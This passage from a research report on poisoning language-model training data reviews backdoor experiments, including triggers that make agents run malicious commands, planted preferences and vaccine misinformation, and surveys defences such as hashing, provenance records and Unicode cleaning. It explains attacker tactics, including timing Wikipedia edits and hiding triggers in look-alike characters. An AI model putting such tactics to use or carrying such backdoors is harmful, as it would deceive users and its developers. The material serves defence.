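| 709 million | +20.7 points | +0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

The models learned the preference about equally well in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it when the researchers fine-tuned them on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. The 2.6 points amount to one or two of the 60 questions, so the preference had nearly disappeared.

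Even with poison at 0.001% of tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points in pretraining and kept 2.3 of them, almost as much as with a hundred times more poison.

### What could reconcile the two results

After post-training, larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones in Hu and colleagues' experiment but less vulnerable in Graf and colleagues'. The experiments differ in at least four ways, any of which could have contributed to the conflicting results.

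The planted behaviours are very different. Ordinary post-training is full of questions and balanced answers, which may weaken a preference even if none of them mention cars, but it contains no examples of how to respond to a secret trigger. The results for other behaviours partly fit this explanation. Safety training removed Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful answers, and training on English answers removed most of the German one. Both kinds of training directly opposed the planted behaviour. But preferences don't always fade, since the ones Zhang and colleagues planted survived in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

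The two studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, which can reveal a preference too weak to affect what the model writes. Hu and colleagues counted commands that the agent wrote, and it succeeded 92.7% of the time when given 32 tries and 50.9% when given one. Neither rate is comparable with the 2.6-point shift that Graf and colleagues found.

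The format of the poison is a less clear explanation. Hu and colleagues found that prose worked far better than chats. In Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, comments without chat labels had no effect left after fine-tuning (−0.3 points), while labelled questions and answers retained a small effect (+2.2 points). However, removing the labels is not the same as stating a rule, and the unlabelled comments still consisted of a question and its answer.

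Variety may matter more than labels. Hu and colleagues wrote about half a million different documents across 10,000 topics and 50 styles, while Graf and colleagues used 40 texts for each pair of companies. Those texts are about 50 tokens each, so filling 0.1% of the largest model's training data would mean repeating every text roughly 25,000 times. A model could almost memorize such texts without forming a preference that carries over to a new chat format.

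The two studies' model sizes only partly overlap. Most of Graf and colleagues' models were smaller than any of Hu and colleagues', and the strongest result for the command backdoor comes from a model three times the size of Graf and colleagues' largest. Where the sizes do overlap, chance has a large influence. At 1.7 billion parameters, the success rate with the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs that differed only in their random seed. Hu and colleagues also trained every model size on the same amount of text in their main experiment. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so those models saw more poison, but they still kept less of its effect.

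A test that plants both behaviours in the same models, with equally varied poison and the same post-training, could settle much of this if it used more than three runs per setting.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) supports the view that post-training often removes only part of a backdoor. In a 7-billion-parameter agent, clean fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40%, and after 150 steps of reinforcement learning it was 44%. A backdoor that the researchers designed to last kept a success rate of 81%. The attacker in that experiment chose how to train the backdoor into the model, so the results are weak evidence about poisoned web pages.

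### Medical misinformation

False facts can do harm without any trigger. To test this, Alber, Yang and colleagues used a language model to write false medical articles and put them into a copy of the Pile (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours, and 2,000 of these were enough to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. That is 0.001%, the same share and number of tokens as in Zhang and colleagues' smallest successful gibberish attack.

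The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful output rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, the usual medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models either. The increase is small compared with the success rates of backdoors, but it affects anyone who asks about vaccines. It occurred even though the Pile contains many genuine medical papers, which should counteract false claims.

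The same 2,000 articles would probably have less effect in a corpus fifty times larger, because the number of accurate articles about vaccines that contradict the false claim would grow too. Other documents don't contradict a trigger in this way.

### Why 250 is not a universal threshold

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Amount of poison | Model size (parameters) | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
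| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million tokens (0.001%) | 604 million to 7 billion | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | 100 million tokens (0.1%) | 604 million to 7 billion | Did not survive |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preferences and false facts | 100 million tokens (0.1%) | 604 million to 7 billion | Survived |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | 600 million to 13 billion | Not tested |
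| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command after a file path | About 500,000 documents (0.1% of tokens) | 4 billion | 92.7% in 32 tries, 50.9% in one |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command after a rare string | 2,500 documents (0.0005% of tokens) | 4 billion | 1.4% in 32 tries, 0.07% in one (single run) |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command after either trigger | 250 documents | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.0% |
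| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | 0.1% of tokens | 1.3 billion | Shift fell from 19.0 to 2.6 points |
| Alber and colleagues | False medical claims | 2,000 articles (0.001% of tokens) | Trained on 100 billion tokens | Unknown |

The figure of 250 comes from the only row in which researchers measured a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, before any post-training. This doesn't require the model to have any skill, recognise a situation or remember a particular answer. The same number of documents planted no measurable behaviour in Hu and colleagues' agents.

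Fewer than 250 documents might be enough for gibberish, since nobody tested the numbers just above 100. Fewer were enough in fine-tuning, where 50 to 90 examples could plant the German backdoor. The number also depends on the learning rate, which sets how strongly a model adjusts to each example. In one series of fine-tuning runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

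A document count is also ambiguous without the documents' length and how often each one appears in training, since pipelines like Olmo 3's repeat some documents and discard others. The figure of 250 is the number of documents that reached the model, and an attacker might have to put a different number online.

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean text is a poor defence against a simple backdoor. A poison rate of 0.00016% was enough to create one. Whether a given number of documents is dangerous depends on what they are meant to teach the model and how much of that post-training will undo.

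## Fixing and verifying the source of each document

A few hundred documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, so a developer can't count on the size of a corpus to dilute poison. The first defence is to record where every document came from. The developer can then check whether a document has changed since someone first listed or collected it. If a source later turns out to be malicious, the developer can also find everything else that came from it, though the records don't identify which documents are poisoned.

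### What to record

For each document, a developer should keep the web address, the time of collection, the raw bytes the server sent, and a cryptographic hash of those bytes.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same code, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 code as a given file. A hash check therefore catches edits that a reader would miss, such as a letter swapped for a look-alike.

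The hash should cover the raw bytes, because the cleaned text changes whenever the developer changes the cleaning. The developer should also keep the raw bytes. Suppose a developer converts every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter, deletes the originals, and then learns that someone has been planting Cyrillic letters in product names. The developer can no longer search for the planted letters, or rerun the cleaning with a better rule to repair the Russian pages that the conversion damaged.

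Raw copies take up a lot of space. The images linked in LAION-5B, a list of five billion image links, take up several hundred terabytes. This is less of a problem for text, since Common Crawl already stores the raw pages, and a developer can note which release and record each document came from.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, also recommends digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Whoever changes a document signs the new version, and the organisation adds it to a database whose existing entries cannot be altered. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails. These measures guard against tampering after the corpus is collected, including by employees.

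### Checking downloads against a list

Hashes help most with datasets that consist of links, where an attacker can buy an expired domain and change what later users download. When the dataset's maintainer lists the file $x_i$ at address $i$, the maintainer also publishes its hash, $h_i = H(x_i)$. A user who later downloads a file $x'_i$ from the same address keeps it only if

$$H(x'_i) = h_i$$

The domain's new owner can serve any file, but not a different one with the same hash.

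A hash works only if it covers the downloaded content and somebody checks it. One release of LAION-5B had hashes of the web addresses and captions, so the hashes stay the same when an image changes. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub had image hashes but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one of the six could check the hashes. For PubFig, users had to run that check separately.

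Six datasets added image hashes after the researchers' warning: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B (LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang). The program img2dataset, which sent about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains, can now check these hashes, but users have to turn the option on.

A strict check also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. The researchers had the original CC-3M images from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023:

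| CC-3M images | Number | Share of the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Online and identical to the original | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million | 55% |

Enforcing the hashes would discard 62% of the images that still download. Nearly all of the changes to those images were probably harmless, since the researchers searched the same dataset and found only one suspicious domain, which served advertisements.

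A perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to similar-looking images, would keep more of the images. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can adjust a malicious image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the researchers do not consider this a real defence.

Text has the same trade-off. Web pages change whenever a site updates a menu or a date, so strict hashes would probably reject even more pages than images, although Carlini and colleagues did not measure this. A looser comparison that ignored such changes could also easily miss a single Cyrillic letter.

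### A page with poison in it from the start

A hash doesn't help if the first version was already poisoned. Suppose an attacker publishes a page on 1 March that looks like a technical note. Like the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments, it states in ordinary prose that an agent should run a certain command when it sees a certain file path. A crawler saves the page on 10 March, and the next day the attacker replaces it with a harmless one.

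| Date | What the software hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The poisoned page, on collection | First hash recorded |
| 1 June | The stored copy, before training | Match |
| 1 June the next year | The stored copy, before training another model | Match |
| Any time after 11 March | The live page, now harmless | Mismatch |

The stored copy passes every check because the hash was computed from the poisoned version. Only the harmless page fails to match, so a developer who trusted the hash would reject that page and keep the poisoned copy.

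Provenance is evidence of where a document came from and whether it has changed, but not of whether its author was honest. All the records in this case are correct, because the page came from that address on that day and nobody has altered the copy since. A signature wouldn't help, because the attacker can sign the page too.

LAION-400M could have a similar problem. Its makers did not save the original image files, so the hashes were presumably computed from a later download. If someone replaced an image before that download, the replacement would now pass the hash check.

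Once someone discovers the attack, the developer can use the records to look up the address, find other documents from the same domain, and work out which models trained on them. Without the records, the developer would have to search the whole corpus for a text that no longer exists online.

### Giving moderators time to undo edits

Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but an attacker who times an edit well can get it copied before they remove it. Carlini and colleagues therefore propose two changes to how Wikipedia makes its copies.

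One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when the program will reach a given article. If volunteers take an average of $\Delta$ hours to remove a bad edit and the copying takes $T$ hours in random order, the share of articles protected from a bad edit is about

$$1-\frac{\Delta}{T}=1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 0.90$$

using the researchers' average of 2.5 hours for the English Wikipedia and a copying time of 24 hours.

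An attacker can currently time an edit to within about an hour, and 32% of undone edits lasted longer than that. Random order would reduce the success rate from that 32% to 10%, so by this rough measure it would prevent two thirds of the successes. The researchers estimated a success rate of only 6.5% for an attacker facing no defence, but comparing the 10% with that figure is less fair, because the 6.5% assumes the least favourable copying time for every edit, while the 10% is an average.

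The other change is to make a copy, hold it back, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Corrections from anyone else are excluded because an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. Extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Half of the undone edits disappeared within five minutes, but the average one lasted 2.5 hours, so a minority of long-lasting edits accounts for most of the risk. Random order does little against an edit that stays up all day. The figures also cover only edits that somebody eventually undid. They leave out look-alike letters that no volunteer ever notices, which neither defence would remove. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker could restore deleted edits from other accounts, or choose articles that few people watch.

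Wikipedia may not have adopted either change, since in its May 2025 guidance the NSA still said that the copies happen at known times, and it recommended the same two changes.

A developer may be able to get part of the benefit without Wikipedia's help. English Wikipedia makes copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. A developer using the copy from the 1st could compare it with the next one and drop passages that volunteers removed in between. Nobody seems to have measured how much poison this would catch.

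### Deciding how far to trust a source

Ordinary web pages have no volunteers checking every edit, and no trusted original to compare them with. The NSA guidance advises developers to use authoritative sources where they can. But for web crawls, it calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". It recommends looking for agreement between sites instead, an idea it takes from Carlini and colleagues. For example, a developer could accept a captioned image only if the same picture and caption appear on many websites.

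Keeping only content that several websites agree on suits captions better than prose. Two people who independently describe an event rarely write the same sentence, so software would have to compare claims instead of wording. This method would also discard facts that appear on only one page, and an attacker who owns many websites can fake agreement. The Pravda network, which republishes the same stories across many sites, might pass such a test more easily than a local newspaper.

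A developer can train on a random sample of the less trusted pages instead of removing them all. If each document from these pages had a 40% chance of being kept, about 100 of 250 poisoned documents would reach the model. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. But an attacker could place 625 documents, so that about 250 would still reach the model. Down-weighting therefore multiplies the number of documents an attacker must place by a fixed factor, but does not rule out the attack.

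Weighting can also help the attacker. Olmo 3's pipeline repeats its top-scoring pages up to seven times. In such a pipeline, 36 poisoned pages with top scores would appear about 250 times in training, although repeated copies may teach a model less than 250 different documents would.

### Separating comments from the rest of the page

Graf and colleagues found that a poisoned comment hardly affects filter results, because filters assess the page as a whole. They suggest separating comments from the rest of the page during text extraction and either removing them or filtering them more strictly, but they have not tested this. It looks feasible for most blogs, since the great majority of pages with comments run on WordPress.

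Removing all comments from scraped pages would stop attackers from using them to plant text, but it would also remove corrections, practical advice and informal language that a model could learn from. Users' posts make up nearly all of a forum page, so a rule that removed all user-written text would leave almost nothing.

A milder option, also untested, is to flag or down-weight only pages where anyone can post without an account. By Graf and colleagues' counts, this would affect about 0.8% of pages (23% of the 3.4% that have comments), which an English corpus could easily do without. The rule would not stop poison that a site's owner adds.

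Their last suggestion is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls, and to treat a page as riskier if new comments have appeared. Common Crawl often has several copies of a page, so the data exist. However, this check would flag every active blog and could never flag a page with only one copy. A developer could use it to choose where to apply stricter filters, but it is too crude for deciding what to delete.

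The NSA guidance similarly recommends that makers of link lists download their data again from time to time and review or remove whatever has changed. For CC-3M, that would mean reviewing 1.8 million images.

### The cost for languages with little web text

Nearly all of these measures work worse in languages with little text online. These languages have fewer independent sites to compare, and their smaller Wikipedias may have too few moderators to catch a bad edit within a day. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could also fill a larger share of the available text in such a language.

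Strict rules also do more harm in small languages. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a corpus contains 50,000 documents in a small language, and 20,000 of them come from forums and pages with open comments. Dropping those pages removes 40% of the documents the model can learn the language from. If they are kept, 250 poisoned documents could make up 0.5% of the documents in that language, whereas they would be 0.0000025% of ten billion English documents. The larger share probably matters more for a slanted opinion or a false fact, which honest text can contradict, than for a backdoor with a rare trigger.

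The NSA guidance advises organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly until there is a better way to establish trust. Developers of English-language models could use books and licensed archives instead, but for many smaller languages, following that advice would leave hardly any training data.

In such a language, it may be better to keep most sources and check them. A person who reads the language could review the largest sites and a sample of the forums, which is impossible for billions of English pages.

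### Signed records made of invisible characters

Publishers can also attach a signed record of origin to their own work. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials. The records are more common in images and videos, but the standard also covers text, and one of its methods stores the record in invisible characters.

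Constable and Hadley (2026) explain in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that C2PA writes the record using Unicode's 256 variation selectors, characters that normally choose between two ways of drawing the character before them. Each selector stands for one of the 256 possible values of a byte. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, which follows version 2.4 of the standard, puts the string of selectors at the end of the text.

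Each selector takes three or four bytes in UTF-8, so a record of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters and almost 20,000 bytes to a file. If these characters stayed in the corpus, many tokenizers would pass them to the model as thousands of meaningless tokens.

This conflicts with stripping invisible characters before training, because stripping deletes the record. Replacing even one look-alike letter changes the text, so it no longer matches the hash in the record.

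A developer can avoid both problems by checking the signature on the raw bytes first, saving the record with the other provenance data, and stripping the characters only from the copy used for training. A cleaning program should not leave variation selectors in place just because C2PA uses them, because anyone can hide other messages in the same characters.

The standard also has methods that don't use invisible characters. According to Encypher, a publisher can put the record, or a link to it, in a visible block such as a comment in program code, or in the HTML of a web page. Text extraction normally removes the HTML, so here too the developer has to check the raw page. C2PA also lets publishers keep the record in a separate repository, where cleaning the text can't damage it.

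The invisible version may not last in its present form. Constable and Hadley point out that it uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record a long discussion of its fragility, security and conformance. The committee recommended formal contact with C2PA and assigned someone to clarify which uses of the selectors break the rules.

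### Official advice and legal duties

The NSA guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends that dataset makers certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious material when they published it, and that developers of large models vouch for their training data. It states that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data, and describes such filtering as "a best-effort endeavor".

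The guidance recommends adding more clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Results that Souly and colleagues published later in 2025 suggest that this does little against a simple backdoor, though it may still help against false claims.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy calls attacks on a few chosen outputs "notoriously challenging to defend against". It lists access controls, data cleaning, and proof of a dataset's origin and integrity to reduce the risk, and suggests adding that proof once the data is clean. A hash of the cleaned corpus helps detect later tampering, but the developer still needs the raw copy and its hash in case the cleaning missed something.

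Neither document is binding, but Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Under a July 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

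## Finding and normalising look-alike and invisible characters

Provenance records don't show whether a page already contained look-alike or invisible characters when the crawler saved it, so a developer has to examine the text itself. Unicode provides several tools for this, but each covers only some of these characters, and most damage some legitimate text.

### One word through the cleaning steps

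Suppose a web page contains the word "planet" with four changes:

- a Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) instead of the Latin letter
- a full-width "e" (U+FF45), a broad form that lines up with Chinese characters in East Asian typesetting
- a zero-width space (U+200B) before the "e"
- a variation selector (U+FE0F) at the end, where it has no effect

The word now has eight code points instead of six, and 15 bytes instead of six. A reader might notice that the "e" is too wide, but the other three changes are invisible in most fonts. The table shows what each step does to this word.

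| Step | Cyrillic "а" | Full-width "e" | Zero-width space | Variation selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| NFKC | stays | becomes "e" | stays | stays |
| Deleting format characters | stays | stays | deleted | stays |
| Deleting default-ignorable characters | stays | stays | deleted | deleted |
| NFKC, then deleting default-ignorable characters | stays | becomes "e" | deleted | deleted |
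| Mixed-script check | flagged | missed | missed | missed |
| Skeleton | becomes "a" | becomes "e" | deleted | deleted |

NFKC normalisation followed by deletion of invisible characters still leaves the Cyrillic letter in "planet", and most tokenizers split the result into unusual pieces. Only the Unicode skeleton restores the word, but it is unsuitable for rewriting text.

### What NFC and NFKC change

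NFC and NFKC are two of Unicode's four normalisation forms. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) bases them on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same. For example, "Å" can be a single code point or an "A" followed by a combining ring. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers forms of a character that may look different, such as a full-width "e" and an ordinary one.

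Both forms work in three steps:

1. Split every character into its parts. NFC does this only for canonical equivalents, and NFKC for both kinds.
2. Put accents and other combining marks in a fixed order.
3. Recombine the parts wherever Unicode has a single code point for the result.

Unicode normalisation leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because the character has no decomposition and is neither canonically nor compatibility equivalent to the Latin "a". It also leaves zero-width spaces unchanged.

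NFC is safe for almost any text. Moe and Roald (2026), in *Stringalign*, recommend it for most research on text because it makes encodings consistent without changing how the text looks. According to the Unicode Consortium, normalisation does replace some older duplicate Chinese characters with their standard counterparts, but variation selectors now record the slight differences in shape.

NFKC can change what a text means. It turns 10⁹ into 109, and "1¼ cups" into "11⁄4 cups", which reads as eleven quarters. A physics paper may use a script "H" and an ordinary "H" for different quantities, and NFKC makes them identical. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

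Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, measured how much these steps remove. They studied watermarks, which use the same characters as the attacks. They calculated how many hidden bits each character could carry in 1,012 sentences from each of 40 language varieties. A character with $k$ possible forms can carry $\log_2 k$ bits, so if cleaning merges eight forms into two, the capacity falls from three bits to one.

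NFKC removed 96% of the look-alike pairs that are compatibility equivalents, but left 93% of the pairs whose characters come from different scripts. It missed the other 4% because the researchers used Python's normalisation library, whose Unicode data was several years old. Of the 8,275 characters in their lists, 158 were newer than that data. Developers should therefore check which Unicode version their cleaning software uses.

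On average, 99% of the combined watermark capacity of look-alikes and invisible characters survived NFC, and 83% survived NFKC. NFC plus the removal of zero-width characters left 51%. Combining the skeleton method with NFKC-style folding and uniform spaces left nothing usable in any language. These percentages don't measure protection against a backdoor, because a trigger needs only one altered word to survive, while a watermark needs many bits.

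### Deleting invisible characters

Unicode assigns each character to a general category, and many cleaning programs delete everything in the category "format" (Cf). That category includes the zero-width space and the joiners, but also a few visible signs, such as the Arabic number sign. Variation selectors are in another category (Mn), along with accents, so these programs leave them in the text.

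A better basis for deletion is the property "default ignorable", which marks characters that software should not display if it doesn't support them. It covers variation selectors and leaves out the Arabic number sign. Neither method removes the old control codes that *BadNL* used as triggers, so a developer has to delete those separately and keep the codes for tabs and line breaks.

Invisible characters are worth removing because models can learn them. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) hid pairs of invisible sequences in documents and fine-tuned models on them. When later given the first sequence, a model tended to produce the second. LLaMA-2-7B did so in 16% of tests with 30 marked blog posts among 1,000 documents, and in 69% with 40. The method is meant to help publishers prove that someone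 trained on their work, but a backdoor works the same way, with a hidden input triggering a learned output. The researchers acknowledge that stripping zero-width characters would defeat their method.

Deleting every invisible character would damage several kinds of text:

- Malayalam, like Persian and Sinhala, needs these characters in some ordinary words. Its word for "eyewitness" is wrong without a non-joiner.
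- Khmer has no visible spaces between words, and writers use zero-width spaces to mark where a line may break.
- Many emoji would fall apart. In an example from Di Cristofaro, a face with spiral eyes turns into a face with crossed-out eyes followed by a "dizzy" symbol.
- In Chinese and Japanese text, deleting variation selectors removes the differences in shape that they record.

Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's document on security, has rules for where joiners belong. Roughly, a non-joiner is acceptable between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. In Indic scripts, either a joiner or a non-joiner is acceptable after the sign that removes a consonant's vowel. The rules are meant for identifiers such as usernames, so a corpus cleaner should use them to flag joiners, not delete them. The rules are also imperfect, since most of the sequences they allow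 in Tamil look the same with and without the joiner.

### Checking for mixed scripts

A mixed-script check looks for words that combine alphabets. It assigns each character $c_i$ a set of writing systems $S(c_i)$ and takes what they have in common:

$$R=\bigcap_i S(c_i)$$

If $R$ is empty, the word is mixed. In the altered "planet", "p" belongs to Latin and "а" to Cyrillic, so $R$ is empty. Digits and punctuation belong to every script, so they don't affect the result. Chinese characters and Japanese syllable signs share the writing system "Japanese", so ordinary Japanese words pass.

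The check misses most kinds of look-alikes in English text. When Nemecek and colleagues applied a version of it to text in Latin script, 94% to 98% of the look-alike capacity remained. Most look-alikes of Latin letters are full-width or mathematical forms, which count as Latin or as belonging to every script. NFKC converts these to ordinary letters, so the two steps complement each other.

A word written entirely in Cyrillic letters, such as the look-alike of "scope", also passes. To catch it, a program has to compare the word with the surrounding text. A single Cyrillic word in an English paragraph is unusual, though it may be a genuine quotation.

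Checks for mixed scripts can also raise false alarms. "α-helix" in a biology paper mixes Greek and Latin, and the Russian for "IT company" often combines Latin "IT" with a Cyrillic word. A program that replaced every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would damage ordinary Russian words, which often contain letters such as "а", "е" and "о". Replacement is reasonable only in a word whose other letters are all Latin, and even then it is better to look at some examples first.

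### Comparing words by their skeletons

The skeleton method in Technical Standard 39 tests whether two strings look alike. The program first puts the characters in the order in which they appear on screen, which matters for Arabic and Hebrew. It then

1. splits accented letters into a letter and an accent;
2. deletes default-ignorable characters;
3. replaces each character with the representative of its look-alike group, using the Consortium's table of confusable characters;
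4. splits accented letters again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The altered "planet" and the normal one both have the skeleton "planet".

Replacing the whole corpus with its skeletons would alter ordinary text, because the table also merges ordinary characters. It turns the digit 1 into a lowercase "l", and "m" into "rn", so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton. The Unicode Consortium says that skeletons are not for display and compares them to hash codes. Skeletons can change with each Unicode version, so a developer who stores them has to recompute them after an update.

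The confusables table matches characters by appearance and NFKC by meaning, so they sometimes disagree. For example, the old-fashioned long "ſ" looks like an "f", but NFKC turns it into an "s". The result can therefore depend on which step comes first. The blogger paultendo counts 31 such disagreements.

The table is also incomplete. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a neural network that compared more than 116,000 characters by appearance and identified 8,452 possible look-alikes missing from the table at the time. Some were false positives, though many seemed genuine. Nemecek and colleagues report that the table has few entries for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic scripts. Finding no look-alikes in a Hindi text is therefore weaker evidence that the text is clean than finding none in an English one.

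### What tokenizers and corpora do by default

Most tokenizers leave look-alike and invisible characters in the text. Of the 14 that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, ten do not normalise text at all, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The Qwen 3 and Aya tokenizers apply NFC, and TokenMonster's applies NFD, which splits accented letters into a base letter and a separate accent. Only XGLM's applies NFKC.

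XGLM's results show a benefit and a drawback of that choice. On questions written in decorative Unicode letters, the accuracy of the model with XGLM's tokenizer fell by 11% relative to plain text, compared with an average fall of 53% across all 14 models. But that model can't write a superscript 2 or tell it from an ordinary 2.

Much less is public about how training corpora handle these characters. Olmo 3's filters work on whole pages, so one altered word in an English article would probably not change whether the page is kept. Developers should assume that a corpus still contains look-alike and invisible characters unless its documentation mentions character cleaning.

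As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a count of look-alike or invisible characters in a web-scale corpus. Such a count would show how much an attacker's characters stand out. In the sentences that Nemecek and colleagues used, 22 of the 40 language varieties already contained some invisible characters, but these sentences were careful translations made for testing, not web pages.

Look-alike and invisible characters also have many innocent sources. People use decorative letters on social media, typists switch keyboard layouts, and language models add odd characters. In April 2025, an education company noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were putting narrow no-break spaces into long answers, and people suspected a hidden watermark. OpenAI said the spaces were a side effect of training. Web pages that copied text from those answers may now contain them.

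### Hidden characters in source code

Trojan Source, an attack described by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, uses characters that control text direction. Arabic and Hebrew need these characters, but in a program they can make the lines on screen appear in a different order from the one the computer reads. A reviewer may therefore approve code that does something different from what it appears to do.

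Trojan Source demonstrated an attack using hidden characters, and in October 2025 attackers used them in a real campaign, known as GlassWorm. They published code editor extensions whose malicious code consisted of invisible characters, so part of the file looked blank.

These cases are good evidence that hidden characters reach public collections of code, where model developers also get training data. But the attackers wanted to run code on people's computers, and nobody has shown that a model learned anything from the files, so the cases are not evidence of data poisoning.

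Cleaning code automatically is risky because changing a single character can change what a program does. A test for an emoji keyboard may legitimately contain joiners, and NFKC could break a program that processes mathematical symbols. It is safer to leave files unchanged, flag direction controls and invisible characters, and set aside any suspicious file as a whole. Most code contains only basic English letters, digits and punctuation, so the number of flagged files should be manageable.

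### Flagging before deleting

A first pass over a corpus should count unusual characters and mixed-script words without deleting any, and record the spelling, web address and page language for each one. Deleting the characters first would remove the evidence of who put them there.

Skeletons are useful for this pass because they group different spellings of the same word. In an invented example, "planet" appears on two million pages, 300 of which have an altered spelling. If the 300 come from 280 websites and use a dozen different characters, they are probably accidents or decoration. If 270 of them use the same Cyrillic letter and come from three websites, someone should review those pages.

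Such clusters are informative because an attacker probably has to repeat the same edit many times. Counting by website can miss someone who posts comments on hundreds of blogs and leaves only one or two altered words on each, so the developer should also count each spelling across the whole corpus.

Each site's counts should be compared with those of similar sites, because language affects them. A Russian technology site will have many more mixed-script words than an English cooking site.

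The costs described above suggest different treatment for different data. Nobody has tested these choices as a set.

| Data | Change automatically | Flag for review |
|---|---|---|
| English and similar prose | Apply NFC; delete default-ignorable characters outside emoji | Words mixing Latin with Cyrillic or Greek; Cyrillic words that look like English ones |
| Persian, Indic languages, Khmer | Apply NFC | Joiners in places where they have no effect; long runs of invisible characters |
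| Mathematics and science | Apply NFC | Ordinary words written in mathematical letters |
| Chat and social media | Apply NFC | Joiners and variation selectors that are not part of an emoji |
| Source code | Nothing | Direction controls; invisible characters; names that mix scripts |
| Labels and other short fields | Apply NFKC; delete default-ignorable characters | Any value that is not on the expected list |

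Dropping the flagged documents costs a large English corpus almost nothing, but in a small language it is worth repairing them by hand.

### Cleaning the training text or the input

A model that never sees altered spellings in training may handle them badly later. In October 2026, Mady, Li and colleagues tested this in *DeBERTa-ConPara* on a classifier that detects AI-written text. Their training data included RAID, which contains texts along with versions altered by eleven kinds of attack, such as look-alike characters, zero-width spaces and paraphrasing.

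They normalised the training texts, the test texts, both or neither. The last column shows the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught when its threshold allowed 1% of human-written texts to be flagged by mistake:

| Training texts | Test texts | AI-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 79.5% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.6% |

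Look-alikes and zero-width spaces accounted for nearly all of the differences. A detector trained on normalised text and tested on raw text caught 11% of the texts with look-alikes and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 86% and 74%. Normalising both the training and test texts raised them to 97%, the same as for unaltered texts.

Normalising turned many altered training texts back into exact copies of the originals, and deduplication then removed the copies. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%. The detector lost its examples of the attacks and also had less training data overall, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

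The researchers trained each version only once. When they trained one setup three times with different random seeds, the results differed by up to 10.7 percentage points. The low score in the first row is therefore convincing, but the ranking of the other three is not.

Only part of this applies to a scraped corpus. In RAID, AI-written texts with look-alikes were still correctly labelled as AI-written, so training on them taught the detector to ignore the disguise. In a poisoned corpus, the attacker has paired the altered text with a wrong answer, so training on it would teach the model the backdoor. The study therefore doesn't justify leaving suspicious text in a corpus.

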